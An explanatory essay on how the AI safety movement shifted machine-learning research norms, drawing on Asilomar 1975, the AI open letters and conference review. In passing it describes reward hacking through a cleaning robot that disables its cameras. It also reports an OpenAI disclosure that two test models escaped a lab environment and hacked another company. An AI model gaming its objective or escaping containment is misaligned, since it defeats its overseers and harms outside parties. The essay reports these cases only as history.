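# How a Small Safety Community Changes the Research Norms of Mainstream AI

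## What research norms are and how a minority can change them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems learn a task from examples or from trial and error, and almost all present-day AI uses it. Since about 2000, a small number of people have argued that AI much more capable than humans could do catastrophic harm, and that researchers should work on preventing this before such systems exist. For most of that time, the field took little notice. In 2019, its three main general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) accepted 2,701 papers, of which 9 were about the safety of advanced AI. In 2026, ICML and ICLR alone accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999 were about this topic.

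Those numbers don't show why it happened. The worried minority may have persuaded the field, or the field may have come to the subject by itself once its products began to go wrong in front of millions of customers. Writing a safety paper is also a small sacrifice for a researcher compared with, say, holding back a profitable model, so the number of papers could rise a hundredfold without much else changing.

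### Norms, and four levels at which they change

A research norm is a shared expectation in a field about what is worth studying, how to test it, what to report and what not to do. Doctors who run a drug trial register it beforehand so they cannot quietly drop a disappointing result. Machine-learning researchers who propose a new method compare it with the best existing one on a well-known test, and reviewers complain if the code is missing. Few of these expectations are laws. People follow them because colleagues, reviewers and employers would otherwise think less of their work.

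In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described the ideals behind such habits: scientists share their findings, judge a claim by its method and not by who makes it, keep their own interests out of it, and practise organised scepticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats norms as those ideals put into practice, as concrete standards for when to accept, share or challenge a claim. One example is "Findings must be independently replicable." This definition covers how a field judges claims but not how it chooses subjects. A field can be strict about evidence and still regard a whole question as a waste of a career, and for people worried about advanced AI, the choice of subject was the earlier obstacle.

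Safety researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers also disagree about evidence. In Navaie's account, the mainstream rewards good average performance, so a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time looks excellent, but someone who wants to rule out a catastrophe cares about the other 0.1%. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie offers this figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate a rate.

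Safety researchers do not reliably meet the stricter standard themselves. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence for an exact rate, but the 95% confidence interval for zero out of ten has an upper limit of about 28%. If the ten are at all typical, independent checking is not common.

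A change in research norms can reach any of four levels:

- Topics, or what researchers study. A doctoral student writes a thesis on how AI systems cheat on their objectives, and finds a job afterwards.
- Methods, or which tools and tests they use. A laboratory searches routinely for a model's worst answers as well as measuring its average score.
- Rules, or what venues, companies or laws require. A conference turns away a paper that lacks a statement its organisers demand.
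- Conduct, or what people give up for safety. A company delays a model that it could sell today.

The levels are ordered roughly by how much effort or sacrifice a change requires, and a change at one level need not lead to a change at the next. A company can employ dozens of people who write safety papers and still release its models on the same dates it would have otherwise. A legislature can also impose rules on a field whose members think them pointless.

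### How machine learning allots attention

Researchers in most sciences publish in journals, but machine learning researchers publish at conferences. They submit a complete paper by a fixed date, a few volunteer reviewers score it, and the organisers accept roughly a fifth to a third of submissions. Acceptance into the main programme builds a researcher's reputation. A workshop paper, presented at a smaller meeting attached to the conference, adds much less to it.

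Journals hardly mattered in 2022 and have gained a little since. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal articles, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a place at its December meeting to give them "increased visibility", so journal articles now reach readers through the conference.

Conference review is noisy. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other had accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected by chance. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. This both hinders and helps a minority, because there is no small board of editors that it could win over or that could keep an unwelcome subject out for long.

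Conferences still certify research, but they no longer control who hears about it. Authors post preprints, papers that no reviewer has yet approved, months before a conference meets. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

The field judges progress largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers worked on it mainly because they had found that methods that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too. In such a field, a concern that nobody has turned into a score is hard to study and publish on. Benchmarks now have their own call at NeurIPS, whose *2026 Conference* page lists "Evaluations & Datasets" separately from the main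 call for papers, along with calls for position papers and reproducibility work.

Research methods go out of date quickly. After BERT, a language model from 2018, beat its predecessors, most earlier techniques for processing language became irrelevant within a few years. Someone worried about AI in 2009 could hardly have invented a safety technique that would still be in use today, but they could have trained students, some of whom would be professors by now, or collected data that others went on using. So a minority that plans decades ahead has reason to train people and build shared tests, even when a clever algorithm would bring quicker credit.

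Companies have become the most important employers of AI researchers. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the outlet that many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the best models. From about 2022, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers, mostly to check how they would look, and that this affects which projects people take on.

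The field therefore has two kinds of gatekeeper. Conference reviewers can make a topic respectable or a test standard, but they have no say in when a company releases a model. The company's managers do, and they can release it without having a paper accepted.

### Where the safety community came from

The safety community consists of the people, organisations and funders whose main aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It began outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and many of today's safety researchers credit his essays and fiction with drawing them in. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known illustration of the worry, an AI told to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into paperclips. His book *Superintelligence* followed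 in 2014. Stuart Russell lent the community his standing as co-author of the standard AI textbook when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016.

Funding came largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find where donations do the most good and that took up AI risk early. Its largest funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also mainly funds. Companies building AI systems also employed safety researchers, starting with DeepMind in the early 2010s and later OpenAI. By the mid-2010s, AI safety had become a field initially focused on alignment, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

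Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, describing an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and sources. It also cites Gebru and Torres, who trace the community's ideas to a second wave of eugenics. The description of the community as insular is hard to dispute, and Transformer, which is friendlier to the community, says much the same. The claim about eugenics is far more contested. It matters here mostly because it affects who in the established field will listen to the community.

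The boundaries of the safety community are disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would bring in work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They show that safety researchers often define the field in similarly broad terms but in practice reserve the label for work on catastrophes from future systems. The boundary of a field affects what its members read, whom they work with and whose standards they apply. It also affects any count of papers. On the broad definition, mainstream machine learning was already doing a fair amount of safety research in 2019, under the name of fairness. The count of 9 papers for that year uses the narrow definition.

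### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain (three of the six), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described concerns about AI safety in the language of mainstream AI research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real systems. They mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside. They thought researchers could discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

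"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective, the quantity that the system tries to maximise. A robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase in its way (negative side effects), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its cameras (reward hacking). Second, the designer may know what the robot should do but be unable to check often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object (scalable oversight). Third, learning can go wrong even with a sound objective. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration) or bring habits from a factory floor into an office (distributional shift).

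Working through possible remedies turned these cautionary tales into research problems. For side effects, the obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, by subtracting from its reward some distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. But then the robot will resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had followed a passive policy $\pi_{null}$, such as standing still. The robot is then no longer penalised for changes it did not cause, but suddenly doing nothing is not passive for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how distance is measured, since some measures treat a spinning fan as constantly changing and others treat it as unchanging. A graduate student can start working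 on these problems with a simulated room.

The paper also suggests experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and getting it to indicate when its output is uncertain on noisy or accented speech. Researchers can find this worth a paper without believing that a catastrophe is coming.

Amodei and colleagues also distanced themselves somewhat from the people who had warned about AI risk. In their related work section, they described a "futurist community", including MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, that had so far done little on modern machine learning. The distance was partly a matter of presentation, since Paul Christiano, one of the six co-authors, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Amodei and Olah helped to found Anthropic.

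Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting AI safety's early technical agenda, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes it as the point where philosophical concerns became a technical programme. Both judgements concern the safety field. The paper's effect on mainstream machine learning is harder to establish because, as it acknowledges, that field already had a large literature on robustness and safe exploration. Part of the paper's contribution was to rename this existing work and give researchers a new reason to do it.

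The translation also had drawbacks. A reader could accept all five problems and still think that talk of human extinction was nonsense. The technical definitions left things out too, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases to look for what was missing.

### A theory of scientific movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) gives a general sociological account of attempts like this one. It tries to explain how new disciplines, subfields and schools come to alter a science. It defines a scientific movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the same intellectual community. Researchers whose proposals meet no resistance are doing ordinary work and don't count as a movement. A movement is also political, because it seeks to shift attention,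 posts and money from some people to others, and it lasts for a limited time.

They offer four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as research funding, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more it has access to places where members and possible recruits meet over a long period, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments.
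4. Its success depends on members framing their ideas so that they fit the concerns of people already in the field.

"Concrete Problems" is a near-textbook case of the fourth. The first fits less well, because the safety movement began with people who had no standing in machine learning, and Russell and the Google researchers came more than a decade later. This doesn't refute the first, which only claims what is "more likely", but it suggests that standing may matter more for how a movement is received than for how it starts. The movement's resources are also unusual, since much of the money came from donors outside the field, who did not need the approval of its grant committees.

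*New academic fields as social movements* presents a related model and highlights a tension that the four propositions do not emphasise. Researchers starting a new field have to argue that existing fields cannot solve its problems, but they also have to win legitimacy by following the norms and style of neighbouring fields. They risk being ignored if they stress the difference too much, and repeating earlier work if they conform too closely.

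In July 2014, two years before "Concrete Problems" appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel about this theory. The interview shows that MIRI knew of the theory, but not that anyone used it as a plan. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel calls it a "largely mistaken belief" that the best new ideas drive science. He argues that good ideas are necessary but not enough, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. His example is the people who deny climate change, who in his view organised before the scientists did. If he is right, a movement's success is evidence of how well it organised, but only weak evidence that it is correct.

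The four propositions come from existing case studies rather than a comprehensive survey of movements, and Muehlhauser presents them as a starting point. Frickel says in the same interview that the theory is "still under development" as a recipe for changing a field. The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that the theory lists conditions that help or hinder a movement but does little to explain how, in a particular case, money or a well-placed department produced the change. The fourth proposition is also weak because it is hard to tell whether a framing fits a field's concerns without waiting to see whether the field takes it up, and by then the proposition explains nothing.

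Frickel and Gross ask when a movement succeeds, by which they mean that it gains adherents, prestige and some institutional stability. A movement could gain all three, along with professorships and conference sessions, while companies went on releasing models exactly as before. Of the four levels, the theory mainly covers topics and methods, with much less on rules and hardly anything on conduct.

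Frickel told Muehlhauser that single case studies, however rich, reveal little about the wider conditions under which movements arise and succeed, and that he would like to see explicitly comparative work. For the safety community, that means studying minorities in other sciences, including ones that failed despite having money, recruits and a well-chosen message, because almost any tactic would look effective if only the successes were studied.

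## Conferences and public statements that win over leading scientists

Researchers who privately worry about a line of work often keep quiet. Colleagues may find the worry silly, employers may find it disloyal, and researchers who have never heard anyone else voice it cannot tell how many others share it. At a closed meeting, respected researchers can try out a concern on their peers without the press reporting it. If they then agree on a text, they publish the concern under many names, and a doctoral student who repeats it can point to the signatures.

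How many scientists sign a public statement depends a lot on who signs first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If one person's threshold is zero, the next person's is one, and so on up to 99, everybody riots. But if the person with a threshold of one now needs two others, only the first person riots. A letter with twenty eminent signatures meets many people's thresholds on the day it appears. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave roughly this reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people who share a view also know that others share it.

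Unlike Granovetter's rioters, however, people who sign letters mostly have to talk rather than act. The best evidence that a meeting and a letter can change what scientists do comes from molecular biology.

### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had inserted three bacterial genes into a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists feared that bacteria carrying the viral DNA might escape and give people cancer. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that his group put off its experiments until it could be sure there was no such risk.

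In June 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the possible hazards of recombinant DNA, and the academy appointed a panel under Berg. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One was putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already carry them. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. It acknowledged that its concerns were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

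The eleven signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had just published the first successful cloning experiment with the technique. They were asking colleagues to give up work that the signatories themselves were best placed to do. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that researchers universally observed the pause, despite widespread consternation. Berg and Maxine Singer both helped organise the conference that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the more critical observers of that conference also credit the organisers with stopping their own experiments.

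The conference met at the Asilomar centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers mainly invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA experiments, along with experts on the hazards.

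Dworkin (1978), one of the four lawyers present, recalls with some astonishment in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that the scientists spent three days showing each other slides. When someone asked about public policy, the organisers ignored the question or put it off until Wednesday night. That night, Dworkin told the participants that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. The point was elementary to lawyers but frightened the scientists, and several of those drafting the conference statement said the next day that the legal discussion had influenced it. The participants received the 2,500-word draft at 8.30 on Thursday morning and had to finish by noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group, but the others adopted the statement by an overwhelming majority.

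The scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the published summary, sets out four levels of containment. At the lowest, laboratory staff wear coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they work behind air locks at negative pressure and shower on the way out. Riskier work also requires biological barriers, which are bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to spread outside the laboratory. The summary defers a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. It recommends that the standards be strictest at the start and change as evidence comes in.

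### From a show of hands to federal rules

An NIH committee spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, the new NIH director, then insisted on a public hearing, to the committee chairman's dismay. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. The pause had lasted long enough for a funding agency to take over, but it might not have lasted much longer.

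On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) announced that its guidelines on recombinant DNA governed research in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon required them for research they funded. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took its money (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Most companies chose to comply. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Scientists and their organisations argued strongly against them, and none passed.

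NIH loosened the rules, although more slowly than the scientists wanted. Fredrickson admits that NIH had included no procedure for revising them and had consulted too few infection experts, who could have explained how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The first revision took until the end of 1978. About 80% of all studies used the standard strain. NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with it in 1980 and exempted the strain in July 1981. That year, David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH committee refused, voting 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

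Asilomar therefore changed both rules and conduct, two of the four levels that matter here. The worry behind it turned out to be mostly mistaken. Berg and Singer say that scientists have run millions of these experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk were right. Fredrickson thought the "overreaction" had seriously obstructed research, but he still held that scientists facing an uncertain risk should pause and then proceed with caution.

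### A narrow agenda

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to who made the rules and what the meeting left out. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists narrowed the question to the risk they knew best, accidental escape from the laboratory, and then expected everyone else to defer to them. The organisers explicitly excluded ethics and biological weapons. The meeting also did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which people fought over in the 1990s when genetically modified crops reached the market. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

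Susan Wright, a historian of the period quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, considers the meeting political from the outset. In her view, the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. Dworkin's account gives this some support, reporting that the one policy point the scientists kept repeating was that avoiding outside control was crucial. The most vocal opponents of the research stayed away and sent an open letter demanding a say for the general public. Dworkin thinks this was their only practical choice, since anyone who attended and lost would have lent the result moral authority.

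Berg and Singer reply that they narrowed the agenda on purpose because time was short, the applications were speculative, and safety was more urgent. Dworkin also defends the organisers. They stopped their own work, invited their opponents and the press, and risked the anger of their profession, and he finds it "hard to believe" that any of them gained by it.

The two sides mostly agree about what happened. The narrow agenda probably helped some 130 scientists agree on detailed rules in three and a half days, but it also left much unsettled. We can only guess whether a broader meeting would have prevented the quarrel over crops. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to "reactive distrust" later. However, researchers make up their minds in the short run, so that is when a minority that wants to change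 their field's research has to persuade them.

### The AI letters

Safety researchers knew this precedent. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written with AI in mind, examines how easily the biologists could delay their research and how concrete the problem was before they became concerned. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, has organised most of the equivalent conferences on AI.

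In January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers, company founders and members of the safety community to Puerto Rico for a meeting without journalists. The resulting open letter called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk got most of the headlines. Within two years, Musk had funded a round of research grants as a direct result of the meeting. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had also appeared and Russell had opened his centre at Berkeley, though neither followed directly from the meeting. By 2016, researchers who wanted to work on safety could cite a letter signed by leading scientists in their field.

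FLI held its next meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, which it chose because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for their research. The meeting produced 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thousands of people signed them, including Bengio, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and California's legislature endorsed them in a non-binding resolution in 2018. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) criticises the principles as vague and asks, for example, what counts as a "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers. The criticism is fair, because it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a principle. The biologists' 1975 statement was more precise and specified, for example, which experiments needed an air lock.

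In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* put the total at more than 10,000 people. No leading company paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July, and within two years OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released stronger models. Blue and Hogan point out that Berg's group called for a pause to gain time for a meeting, whereas FLI held its meeting first and called for a pause six years later. They also argue that FLI's approach strengthens industry's control over AI governance. That criticism fits the 2017 principles better than the pause letter, which asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily.

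Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing did not require them to change anything. The political response was larger this time. By the end of 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain had held an international summit on it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

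It is unclear how much of this the sentence caused. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) dates the growing attention to safety in AI policy to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, before either letter. Politicians also did not simply adopt the signatories' view of the problem. At the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs.

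The next appeal from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for far more. On 22 October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans across the board. The ban should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in", according to the text reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and FLI later reported almost 65,000. A few researchers from the leading companies signed, but the heads of those companies did not. No government has imposed such a ban. By March 2026, the campaign was addressing voters at least as much as scientists. That month FLI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026),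 along with trade unions, teachers and Christian leaders.

All 1,171 signatories of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* worked at frontier AI companies. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who ten years earlier had written "Concrete Problems" with Chris Olah, another signatory. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea and that Meta declined to comment. The subject was already in the news because, a week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company.

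The statement has had only a few months to take effect. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in late November a congresswoman was still asking how many more engineers and scientists had to issue warnings before Congress regulated the industry. The request is modest, because the signatories want somebody to create a way to slow or stop AI development but do not promise to use it or to slow down in the meantime. Berg's committee, by contrast, deferred its own experiments before it asked others to do the same.

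### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton and Bengio are a very good test of Frickel and Gross's proposition about dissatisfied people of high standing. Both had themselves spent years in a minority defending neural networks, and by 2023 few people in AI had higher standing.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people, but no longer thought so. He had also come to believe that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share what they learn. Bengio had thought human-level AI was several decades to a century away, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Both signed public letters, and Bengio also turned his research towards safety and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue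 it.

The safety movement was more than twenty years old when Hinton resigned, so he and Bengio can only have changed how the field received it. They probably did, because after May 2023 nobody could dismiss the fear of extinction as something only outsiders believed. But their influence is hard to prove. Both men say they changed their minds mainly because of what the new models could do, and millions of other people were trying the same models in the same months, so the models may have changed the field's views even without Hinton and Bengio. The safety community probably deserves some credit for having arguments ready when the two men went looking for them, but it did not convert them in Puerto Rico, as they carried on with their work after signing the Puerto Rico letter.

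LeCun shared the prize and had the same information, but he remained unpersuaded. He thinks enlarging language models will not produce human-level intelligence, because they lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. He also argues that humans wish to dominate because they evolved as a social species, not because they are intelligent, and that engineers could build machines with goals and guardrails that keep them obedient. He expects safety to come as it did for jet engines, through gradual improvement of real designs. He warns that frightening legislators helps large companies obtain rules that would crush open-source competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, shares that last suspicion. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

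The first of these arguments, that AI cannot plan, has aged worst. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI describes AI that performs superhuman feats of software engineering and makes breakthroughs in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with an inability to plan. These abilities do not weaken the argument about dominance, because a very capable system can still do as it is told. The safety community usually answers that a machine can cause harm without wanting power if it competently pursues a badly chosen goal. The warning about large companies concerns motives and would not make the danger smaller even if it were true.

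Which of the three men signed each text also roughly reflects how much it demanded. All three signed the 2015 letter, which asked for more research. Only Bengio signed the call for a pause. Hinton declined because he thought that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not. Hinton and Bengio both signed the sentence about extinction and, in 2025, the call for a prohibition. LeCun signed none of the last three. No organiser in AI has yet persuaded nearly every famous researcher to sign a demand that requires sacrifice. The letters have therefore had the most effect on what researchers study, by making safety a respectable topic. They have perhaps helped bring about some rules. Some individuals, such as Hinton, have changed their conduct, but no company has held back a model because of a letter.

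### Why biologists could stop

Berg's committee asked for very little by comparison. It named two types of experiment, and a biologist could postpone those and immediately do other work in the same laboratory. Training more powerful models, by contrast, is central to an AI company's work, and the model that might be dangerous is also the next product. Recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet in 1975, and its products mostly arrived from the mid-1980s onward.

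The biologists also had a common funder, NIH, which supported most of the affected research and so could make the result of their vote a condition of funding within sixteen months. Quartz names the institutions involved as a key difference from AI. Berg had written that most scientists doing recombinant DNA research in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could therefore meet and speak their minds, whereas most AI scientists today work for private companies. A grant agency can't enforce research norms by withholding funding from a company that pays for its own computers.

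Asilomar's small size also mattered. Dworkin compares it to a New England town meeting, where people who live close together and can watch each other need to agree, and then feel that the agreement is "morally binding". Such an agreement may still be possible among the chief scientists of five or six AI companies. It is harder to imagine among their shareholders, or between American and Chinese companies that suspect each other of carrying on with the work. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges this obstacle when it says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

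Molecular biologists themselves later came to doubt the method. In 2000, many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials to ask whether the model still worked. Blue and Hogan report that they thought it did not, partly because commercial interests had given scientists too large a stake in the outcome for anyone to trust them to regulate themselves.

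## Workshops, tracks and separate venues

Working on AI risk takes years, far longer than signing a letter about it, and in machine learning that work advances a career only if conferences accept the papers. A student who read the 2015 letter and wanted to study how AI systems cheat on their objectives still had to find reviewers who thought the subject belonged in the programme. Researchers with minority interests in machine learning have usually found such reviewers by starting in a conference's workshops and moving towards its main programme.

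### From a workshop to a conference

A new topic can pass through five stages, although some topics skip a stage and many stop early.

1. A few researchers propose a workshop. NeurIPS went by the name NIPS until 2018, and NIPS's *Call for Workshop Proposals* for 2007 listed the criteria, which included the calibre of the speakers and whether the workshop tried to set an agenda. Another was fit with attendees' interests, "as evidenced by previous NIPS papers and workshops", which is awkward for a topic that has had neither.
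2. The workshop's organisers invite short papers and review them lightly. ICML's *Call for Abstracts* (2009), for a workshop on neural networks, asked for one or two pages and promised a decision in two weeks. Authors whose abstracts got in received a two-minute talk and a poster. They could usually submit a full version to a main conference later, so they risked little.
3. People who met at the workshop start to review for the main conference, which always needs more reviewers.
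4. The conference adds the topic to the subject areas in its main call for papers. Authors choose an area when they submit, and this helps the organisers find reviewers who know it.
5. The topic gets a track with its own chairs and criteria, or a conference of its own.

Most of these stages help a minority by making it more likely that a paper reaches someone who thinks its question is worth asking.

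### The arithmetic of three reviewers

At least three people normally review a paper. If a share $p$ of all reviewers is sympathetic to a topic and the conference assigns three reviewers at random, the chance that none of them is sympathetic is $(1-p)^3$. This is 86% if $p$ is 5%, and 42% if $p$ is 25%.

One friendly reviewer is often not enough. If a share $p$ of reviewers is sympathetic, the chance that at least two of the three are is $3p^2(1-p)+p^3$, which is 0.7% when $p$ is 5% and 16% when $p$ is 25%. Five times as many sympathisers make a friendly majority more than twenty times as likely. A topic can seem hopeless for years and then become publishable quite quickly as sympathisers join the reviewer pool, even if no existing reviewer becomes more sympathetic.

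These numbers are only illustrative, because conferences try to match papers with experts. This matching is also why a subject area is valuable. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021, and 5% of them would be 400 people. If each took four papers, they could give three reviews each to more than 500 papers. The organisers would only need to find those 400, without converting anybody. Sympathetic reviewers need not be lenient, since a reviewer who knows a subject is also better at spotting weak work on it.

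*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives the full results of an experiment at NIPS 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs, had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so a different committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers. The often-quoted figure of 57% for this share comes from assuming that each committee accepted 22.5% of papers, when they accepted about 26% of these.

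Cortes and Lawrence also split each review score into parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality of paper $i$ on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With differences in generosity removed, the shared part and the personal part varied almost equally (1.28 against 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Scores correlated significantly with citations seven years later among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising poor papers than at picking out the best.

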